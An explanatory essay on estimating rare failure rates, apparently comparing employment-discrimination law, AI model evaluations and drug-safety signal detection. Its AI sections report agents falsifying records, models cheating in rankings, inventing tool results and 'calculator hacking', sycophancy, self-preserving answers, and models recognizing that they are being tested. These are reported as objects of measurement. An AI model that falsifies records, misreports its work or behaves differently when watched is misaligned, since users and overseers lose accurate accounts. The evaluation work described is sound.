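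Reacting to a disparity can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam that 64% of white candidates had passed, compared with 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that this difference was enough for the first stage of an adverse-impact case. It still ruled against the city, because discarding the results was a decision based on race and the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. This resembles an evaluator's false alarm, since the disparity justified an investigation but not discarding the results.

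### The Guidelines in late 2026

The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers toward decisions based on race. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, but OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The latest reported step is White House review of the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, so the rescission does not appear to be final. Rescission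 would not change Title VII, and employees and state agencies could still bring adverse-impact claims.

### Pass rates and failure rates in AI testing

The evaluator's results can be described in the same two ways as Boston's. The new model falsified no record in 99.96% of its runs, and the previous model in 99.99%. It is accurate both to call the new model "99.96% safe", as a developer might, and to say that it failed four times as often as the previous one, as a critic might.

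| Comparison | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston drug tests | 0.99 | 4.7 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 90 of 500 officers dismissed against 0 of 1,200 | 0.82 | Undefined (18% against 0%) | 18 percentage points |
| New model against previous model | 0.9997 | 4 | 0.03 percentage points |

The ratio of two models' pass rates is nearly useless for rare behaviors because it hardly varies. If both models fail in fewer than 1% of runs, the ratio must lie between 0.99 and about 1.01, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. The new model could falsify records in 2,000 of its 10,000 runs and still satisfy a four-fifths rule for pass rates.

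The same rule would be far too sensitive if applied to failure rates. Two cases against one would violate it, although a single extra case is very weak evidence of a real difference. The ratio would also remain 4 if the same cases had come from 10 million runs per model instead of 10,000.

The choice of ratio can change which of two differences looks larger. In Gray Swan's ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra (4.1% against 0.8%), while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated only 1.2 times as often as Grok 4.7 (62.8% against 50.9%). The second pair differs more, however, when the ratio is taken between rates of honest runs. Opus's rate is 97% of Astra's, while Gemini's is 76% of Grok's, which is low enough to fail a four-fifths rule.

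The odds ratio is a partial solution. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of passes, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. For the Boston tests it is (55/4,167) ÷ (30/10,805), or about 4.8. Counting passes instead of failures gives the inverse, about 0.21, so both descriptions imply the same strength of association. When failures are rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of failure rates, which is a good technical reason to compare failures in those cases. But the odds ratio also doesn't measure how many people are affected.

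The choice of rate also depends on which outcome matters for the decision. In hiring, that outcome is getting the job, so it makes sense to compare selection rates. In Boston it was testing positive, because that could end an officer's career. For the evaluator it is a falsified record, because thousands of honest runs don't repair the accounts in the four dishonest ones. But if the test measured how often the agent finishes routine errands, and the user only had to try again when it failed, the success rate would describe the agent's usefulness better, and 99.96% and 99.99% would be almost the same.

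An evaluator should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report the counts for both models alongside it. The counts let readers calculate the other measures and see that the fourfold ratio is based on five cases.

In *Jones*, the plaintiffs treated eight years of hair tests as a single practice to show a significant difference. They later argued that the department had to defend more than a dozen versions of the test separately, and the court did not let them do both. Likewise, an evaluator who combines several versions of a scenario to get enough cases should draw a conclusion about the combined set. A claim that one version is responsible needs evidence from that version's own runs.

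### How an evaluation differs from a lawsuit

Adverse-impact law is about differences between groups. If Boston's test had wrongly identified 5% of black officers and 5% of white officers as drug users, there would have been no adverse impact by race, however many careers it ended. An evaluator of an AI model has to judge the rate of dangerous behavior itself as well as the change from the previous model, because the previous model may not have been acceptable. If both models falsified 4 records in 10,000 runs, the new one would be no worse, but a bank that relied on either would still have false entries in its accounts.

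Courts also decide cases on the arguments the parties make. The First Circuit could set aside the question of independence because the department had raised it too late and too vaguely. If an evaluator wrongly assumes that runs of the same scenario are independent, the published interval will be too narrow even if nobody objects.

The strongest objection to a size requirement in *Jones* largely does not apply to AI testing. The court needed one standard that judges and juries could apply predictably to every employer and practice. A developer can set a separate tolerable rate for each behavior before the test, much lower for falsified records than for formatting faults, and explain the reasons. Choosing the rates still takes judgment, but everyone will know them in advance, and they can reflect how serious each harm is, which Kayatta thought no single measure could do.

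An evaluator can also usually get more data, whereas the Boston plaintiffs had to rely on the tests the department had already run.

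## Working out what a rare rate means in deployment

If a company uses the agent for 10 million tasks a day and those tasks resemble the test scenarios, the observed rate of 0.04% means about 4,000 falsified records a day. The exact interval for 4 cases in 10,000 runs gives a range of about 1,100 to 10,200. Even if the evaluator had found no cases, the upper limit from the rule of three would have been 3,000 a day.

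But the evaluator wrote the scenarios to tempt the agent, and most real tasks won't tempt it. If only one task in 1,000 resembles the tests, and the agent never falsifies records in the others, the average falls to 4 a day. Sampling error makes the top of the first range about nine times the bottom, while the estimate changes a thousandfold depending on whether all tasks or only one in 1,000 resemble the tests.

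The daily total also depends on tasks that don't resemble the tests. If the agent falsified a record in one per million of those, that would add 10 cases a day to the 4 from tasks that do, and the evaluator would have no relevant test results.

A better projection uses a separate rate for each kind of task and weights it by that task's share of real use. The payment scenario makes up 1 in 500 test runs. At that share, the agent would handle 20,000 duplicate payments a day and, at the observed 15%, falsify 3,000 records, three-quarters of the total. Suppose the company checks its logs and finds duplicate payments in one task per 100,000. The agent would then handle 100 a day and falsify about 15 records, with a range of 3 to 38. Checking the logs takes much less work than running more tests, and here it changes the estimate far more.

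When the expected count is low, the chance of at least one event may be more useful. For n tasks with a rate of p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That averages one harmful response a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

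### How much the inputs matter

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the rate. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, they estimated that a small Qwen model would give a harmful response 1 time in 5,000 to the original wording and 45% of the time to the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings should be expected to have a high rate, but this gap is more than 2,000-fold, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for the same request worded differently.

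Eshra and colleagues found something similar when they generated artificial prompts in two ways and measured how often a model's response ran to at least 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One Nvidia model's responses were that long for 54.5% of the prompts generated one way and 0.9% of those generated the other. The researchers caution that neither figure estimates how often such long responses occur in real use.

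### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* deals with the narrower problem of forecasting how the risk grows when there are many more queries in deployment than in testing. It assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

Their method relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to that query shows the behavior. This probability can be low without being zero. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Estimating elicitation probabilities lets an evaluator see how close each query came to producing a failure, whereas recording one response per query shows only a pass or a fail.

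Much of the deployment risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Anthropic assumes that, for large n,

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − k × ln n

where c and k are constants. The researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

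For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The top query in 10,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the top query in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing.

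The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The largest values in samples from many distributions tend toward one of three shapes. Anthropic assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. Whether the assumption holds for a particular behavior has to be tested.

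Anthropic tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological materials, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

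Anthropic's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. Anthropic's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's method forecast too low a rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and a low forecast gives false reassurance. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

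Anthropic also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability passes a set threshold, such as 50%, when the test contained too few such queries to measure that share directly. These forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. Anthropic forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response as well. In forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

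In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and were right three times out of four about whether it would pass 50%. This is encouraging because this measure is closer to what an evaluator would want to know.

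Anthropic also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

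These forecasts went at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Anthropic thinks the method would extend to billions of queries, but nobody can check this without running that many. The researchers also didn't test what happens when real queries differ from test queries, for instance because attackers adapt to the model.

The evaluator in the example couldn't use this method yet. Twenty runs per scenario are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of 1% from zero. The method also needs ten scenarios that produced cases, and only two of the 500 did. Anthropic had the same problem in its Haiku experiment, and raised the number of responses per query from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful response.

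### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling makes better use of a limited number of runs. The evaluator oversamples the situations where failures are likely, then gives each result a weight that corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose the agent has already made a mistake in 1% of real tasks, and it falsifies a record in 1% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would produce one case on average, and often none. The evaluator instead picks 5,000 tasks that involve a mistake and 5,000 routine ones, and finds 50 cases. Tasks with a mistake make up half of the sample but 1% of real use, so each case gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The 50 weighted cases add up to 1 in 10,000 tasks, which is the correct rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, compared with about 100% for random sampling.

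Under the same weights, each routine task counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, so a single unexpected case among them would nearly triple the estimate. Even if the 5,000 routine tasks produce no cases, their true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000. Importance sampling is a big improvement only if the evaluator is right about where the failures are.

Angell and colleagues use it on a model's responses instead of its tasks. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful responses become more common, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write the same text:

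estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of responses, h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce x. If 250 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

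On five models with public parameters, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most when the behavior was rarest.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the highest elicitation probability among held-out queries, with good results. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the estimation and held-out sets. That overlap would make the prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of request.

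An outside evaluator usually can't use this method on a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internals. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. In a long agent run, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is a product over every step, so a few runs could get nearly all the weight. And if the original model misbehaves in some way that the altered model rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the sample.

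*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of runs to learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, then samples those questions more often and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 100 million runs to be that precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

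Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. Suppose a tenth of runs reach the first of four stages, and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next. Then one run in 10,000 reaches the last stage, and estimating the four 1-in-10 chances takes far fewer runs than estimating the 1-in-10,000 chance directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the researcher scores samples by how close they come to the event, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage.

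Eshra and colleagues used a version of this that needs only a model's prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason at length, would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens for about 3 in 10,000 of their artificial prompts. This took 3,700 runs. Random sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one case. The method's average estimates agreed with those from random sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

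Splitting suits response length because length increases gradually. A falsified record is either present or absent, so the evaluator would have to define intermediate stages, such as noticing the mistake, opening the log and changing the entry. The evaluator could then run many copies of the agent onward from each run that reached a stage.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts similar techniques from statistical physics and describes the field as in its infancy. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, which is very different from the behavior of an agent with access to a company's accounts.

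The main weakness of this research is that the estimates are hardest to check when they are most needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that checking an estimator requires a trustworthy reference value, but getting one by random sampling takes too many samples when the event is rare. Its experiments therefore include artificial events, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 random responses per query as their reference. If 10 of those are harmful, the exact interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. For one query, their method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of random responses could confirm. The evidence for these methods is fairly good for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 and limited below that.

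### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real conversations, which avoids most of the guesswork about how closely test prompts resemble real use. Williams and colleagues picked random points in past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after the user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader labeled the replies, and the share that showed a behavior became the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same grader on the new model's real replies.

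The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and software that connects to the models directly, so the rates mainly describe consumer chat.

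Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, the researchers registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, that it would do better than forecasts based on adversarial prompts (real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave), and that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The results did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better overall. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected a baseline rate miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The comparison with adversarial prompts favored the simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

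The next table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
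| Stating facts it believed to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The scoring rule gave the most weight to large misses on common behaviors. Without calculator hacking and the invented facts, the simulation would have been more accurate overall than the previous rates.

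The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. They found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied.

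The simulation looks better than adversarial prompts at predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half across a release, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and adversarial prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). However, the two methods gave different results in only five cases. The simulation was right in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.0625 by the same coin-toss reasoning as for falsified records. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the adversarial prompts predicted no change because they had produced no failures in any of the models.

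Of the 20 behaviors, 11 changed a lot with GPT-5.4, and for 8 of those the simulation's rates were also closer than the previous model's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the previous model's rates, because using them as a forecast assumes no change, which is certain to be wrong for behaviors chosen because they changed a lot. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviors those will be. For the nine behaviors that changed less, the simulation was closer in only three.

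Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests, which the researchers measured with GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model judged the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| The model's reasoning discussed how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

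In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations. A developer using the method would have a new model replay an older model's conversations, and the new model might detect something odd more often.

### Agents and public data

Falsifying a log takes several actions, and each depends on how the company's systems respond. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems would be dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and a read-only network connection. A judge model shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%. An evaluator with access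 to a company's past agent runs could try the same approach on payment tasks.

Outside evaluators rarely have that access. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is surprisingly close for conversations two to three years old. But for six agent-related behaviors, including invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Falsified records belong with those six, so public chats would be a poor basis for projecting their rate.

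Even private data goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. A projection of 4,000 falsified records a day is therefore an average for one period's mix of tasks, and the company should update it as the mix changes.

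### One failure in ten million

The registered limit for new kinds of misbehavior, 0.003%, comes from the size of the sample. A kind of misbehavior that occurs at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would detect any kind that appeared ten times. The audit found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. In a retrospective test, it would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Because that test covers only one behavior, and a fairly common one, it is weak evidence that the audit would detect subtler misbehavior.

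If a company runs 10 million tasks a day, a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of them happens about 300 times a day. A behavior that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages, the lowest rate OpenAI says it can measure, would still happen 50 times a day at one message per task.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day at this company, but a simulation of 1 million conversations has only a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require 30 million conversations, which would contain three real failures on average. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would have to find the real failures among about 300 false flags.

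Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, which is another use of importance sampling. This could reduce the number of replays needed if the developer can identify those conversations. It would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because users of the old model could not have started conversations that involve it.

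## How drug regulators act on a handful of reports

Drug trials can also miss rare dangers. A company usually tests a new drug on 1,000 to 3,000 people before approval. Even with 3,000 people, there is only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that kills 1 patient in 10,000. Regulators usually learn about such reactions later, from a few reports, and they have had decades to work out when so few justify a response.

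Most of these reports are spontaneous, meaning a doctor or patient noticed a problem, suspected a drug and reported it without having to prove anything. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of reports. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts about 1.8 million reports on approved drugs in 2025, of which 1.3 million were spontaneous.

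Regulators search these reports for signals. EMA's *Signal management* defines a signal as information on a new or known adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that requires further investigation. The fuller definition in the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* adds that the causal link must be likely enough to justify checking it and, when necessary, taking remedial action. An unusually high number of reports is only a statistical alert until somebody reads them and judges that they could reflect a real reaction.

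### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, or what share of the reactions to it were reported. Statistical screens therefore compare reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one drug, 4 of which describe fainting.

| | Fainting | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 4 | b = 196 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

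The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides fainting's share of this drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 2% / 0.5% = 4

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed what became the customary screen, which requires at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. A value of 4 corresponds to a p-value of just under 0.05.

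If this drug had nothing to do with fainting, about 1 of its 200 reports would mention it. With 4 such reports, chi-squared is about 9, or about 6 after Yates's correction, which lowers the value to allow for small counts. Either value is high enough to trigger an alert. With 3 reports, the PRR would be 3, but the corrected chi-squared would be only 2.2, too low for an alert.

The screen therefore combines a size cut-off with a significance test, which the First Circuit refused to do in *Jones*. The combination is easier to defend here because passing only leads to a review, and regulators have other ways to notice a reaction that fails.

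The evaluator's 4 falsified records against 1 would fail this screen, with a corrected chi-squared of 0.8. The ratio is also 4, but the comparison group has a single case instead of 500.

When Evans and colleagues applied the screen to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK, it produced 481 alerts from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the disease being treated, and only the remaining 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation.

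### Shrinking ratios based on few reports

If only 0.01 reports are expected, a single report gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 100, although it could easily be a coincidence. Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling ratios toward 1, most strongly when there are few reports.

One common measure, the information component, is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, with half a report added to each count. If there is one report and 0.01 were expected, the addition reduces the ratio from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 3. If there are 400 reports and 100 were expected, the ratio hardly changes from 4.

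In the fainting example, the ratio falls from 4 to 3, and its 95% interval starts at about 0.9. The usual rule requires the whole interval to be above 1, so this method gives no alert, but a fifth report would trigger one. Another method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to decide how much to shrink each ratio. Its usual threshold is stricter and requires the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2.

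Which of these measures a regulator uses seems to matter less than where it sets the threshold. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites studies in which different measures performed about equally well when each had a suitable threshold.

### What the ratios cannot show

Since a PRR compares shares of reports, it can change even if the drug's risk stays the same. Suppose doctors submit another 200 reports about the same drug, all describing a harmless rash. Fainting now makes up 4 of 400 reports, so the PRR falls to 2 and the corrected chi-squared to about 1. The alert disappears, although the drug is as likely to cause fainting as before.

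Publicity can increase reporting. If a newspaper links a drug to fainting, doctors may report cases they would previously have ignored. Two people may also report the same patient, and these duplicates matter when counts are small. If 2 of the 4 fainting reports described one patient, there would be only 3 cases and no alert. EMA assessed about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025.

For these reasons, the review of disproportionality methods warns against using the ratios to estimate how often a reaction occurs or to rank drugs by safety. It also notes that an absence of alerts doesn't show a drug is safe.

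Spontaneous reports work best for rare events that drugs often cause. They work less well for common events such as heart attacks, because doctors have little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient has one. The painkiller rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks. According to the review, insurance and medical records could have revealed this about four years before spontaneous reports did.

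### How well the screens work

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested a screening rule against historical data. The rule required at least three reports and a PRR whose 95% interval lay entirely above 1. The fainting example would meet this rule, with an interval from 1.5 to 10.6.

The study covered 191 products from September 2003 to March 2007. During that time, regulators and companies added 405 medically important reactions to the products' official information. The researchers checked whether the screen would have flagged each reaction before the usual methods did.

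| Result of the screen | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the usual methods | 217 | 54% |
| Alert after the usual methods | 79 | 20% |
| No alert during the study | 109 | 27% |

When the screen detected a reaction earlier, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. It also produced 1,561 alerts that needed assessment, or about 7 for each reaction it found early. That is a lot of work, but probably worth it for more than two years' warning of an important reaction. The researchers recommended using the screen alongside established methods because it missed many reactions.

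The study could only count reactions that somebody eventually recognized. Some apparently false alerts may have been real reactions that nobody had confirmed by 2007, which would make the screen better than it looks. But reactions that both the screen and the usual methods missed don't appear in the 405, so the screen's true catch rate could be lower.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real reactions. On the same European database, raising the minimum from three reports to five reduced false positives by 25% and lost 12% of the true signals that the screen had detected early. Raising the PRR threshold gave a worse balance between the two. EMA explains that the PRR is correlated with how much a drug increases the risk of a reaction, so a higher cut-off tends to exclude real reactions whose risk the drug increases only modestly. A minimum of five reports seems reasonable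 for an old drug with well-known risks, but harder to justify for a new one.

Regulators still dismiss most alerts. In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About two-thirds came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the others came from scientific literature. The staff closed 74% as not valid and sent 33 (2.7%) to the EU's drug safety committee. National regulators sent the committee another 27.

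The committee's responses to those 60 signals were mostly mild. It recommended changing the product information for 26 and continuing routine monitoring for 12, and it was still assessing 21 at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine.

### Events that go to review whatever the statistics say

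The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of designated medical events, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. EMA and national regulators give reports of these events special attention even without a statistical alert. The list had 62 terms in January 2023, including anaphylactic shock, liver failure and blindness.

The main justification for acting on a handful of reports is Bayesian. If drugs cause most cases of a condition, one report is already fairly good evidence that a drug was responsible, and the doctor has identified which drug they suspect. One report is very weak evidence if drugs cause only 1% of cases, as might be true of a common illness. EMA excludes conditions that are common in the general population.

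An event's seriousness alone wouldn't justify the same response. EMA points out that a serious event isn't obviously more likely than a mild one to have been caused by the drug, although it matters more if it was. Many people who die while taking a medicine die of the disease it was treating, so urgently reviewing every reported death could produce many false alarms.

It is less clear whether the list speeds up detection. Among 4,520 signals that regulators and researchers made public between 1986 and 2020, those about designated events had a median of 15 supporting reports, compared with 20 for the rest. Both kinds typically took nine or ten years from the first report to publication. These data begin decades before the 2017 guideline recommended keeping such a list, so they are a weak test of the list's effect.

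The quality of the reports affected detection time more than the type of event did. Signals based on well-documented reports typically took only two or three years to detect. This doesn't prove that better documentation speeds up detection, since doctors may write fuller reports when the cause is obvious. But a reviewer can plausibly act sooner on four detailed reports than on four that omit the dose and the date.

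### Hy's law

In a clinical trial, one or two cases can be enough to stop a drug. The best-known example is severe liver injury, which kills the patient or requires a transplant. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), liver injury had caused more safety withdrawals than any other problem over the previous 50 years. Most of the drugs withdrawn for liver injury caused death or transplant in no more than about 1 patient in 10,000, so trials rarely included a case.

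Trials do include milder injuries. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood, where a routine test can detect them. But many drugs cause some leakage and no serious harm. Tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, raises enzyme levels in as many as half of patients without causing severe injury.

A more specific warning is a rise in bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver removes from the blood. The liver can remove far more bilirubin than it normally needs to, so the level rises only after the injury has destroyed most of this spare capacity. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that 10% to 50% of patients died when a drug damaged their liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, the yellowing that comes from high bilirubin. FDA staff turned his observation into a rule for judging drugs and called it Hy's law.

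FDA's guidance defines a Hy's law case by three criteria. More patients on the drug than in the control group have liver enzyme levels at least three times the upper limit of normal. At least one of those patients also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without early signs of blocked bile flow. Doctors can find no other explanation for these results, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

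FDA estimates that severe injury occurs at about a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases. In large studies in Spain and Sweden, about 10% of patients died or needed a transplant when their drug-related liver injury came with jaundice or high bilirubin. A drug that causes severe injury in 1 patient in 10,000 should therefore produce a Hy's law case in about 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If none appears, severe injury probably affects fewer than 1 patient in 10,000.

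This resembles multilevel splitting, except that the FDA takes the probability of the last stage from other drugs instead of measuring it for the new one.

FDA calls one Hy's law case worrisome and two highly predictive. Its guidance describes five drugs:

| Drug and use | Hy's law cases in trials | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol, a beta blocker | 2 in about 1,000 patients | FDA did not approve it; a study in Portugal revealed fatal liver injury |
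| Tasosartan, for blood pressure | 1 | FDA asked for much larger trials, and the company gave up |
| Bromfenac, a painkiller | 2 in 1,195 | FDA approved it for short-term use; it left the market within a year, after deaths and transplants |
| Troglitazone, for diabetes | 2 in 2,510 | FDA approved it; it left the US market three years later, after many cases of liver failure |
| Ximelagatran, for preventing blood clots | At least 13 in about 7,000 | At least one trial patient died of liver injury; the drug never reached the US market |

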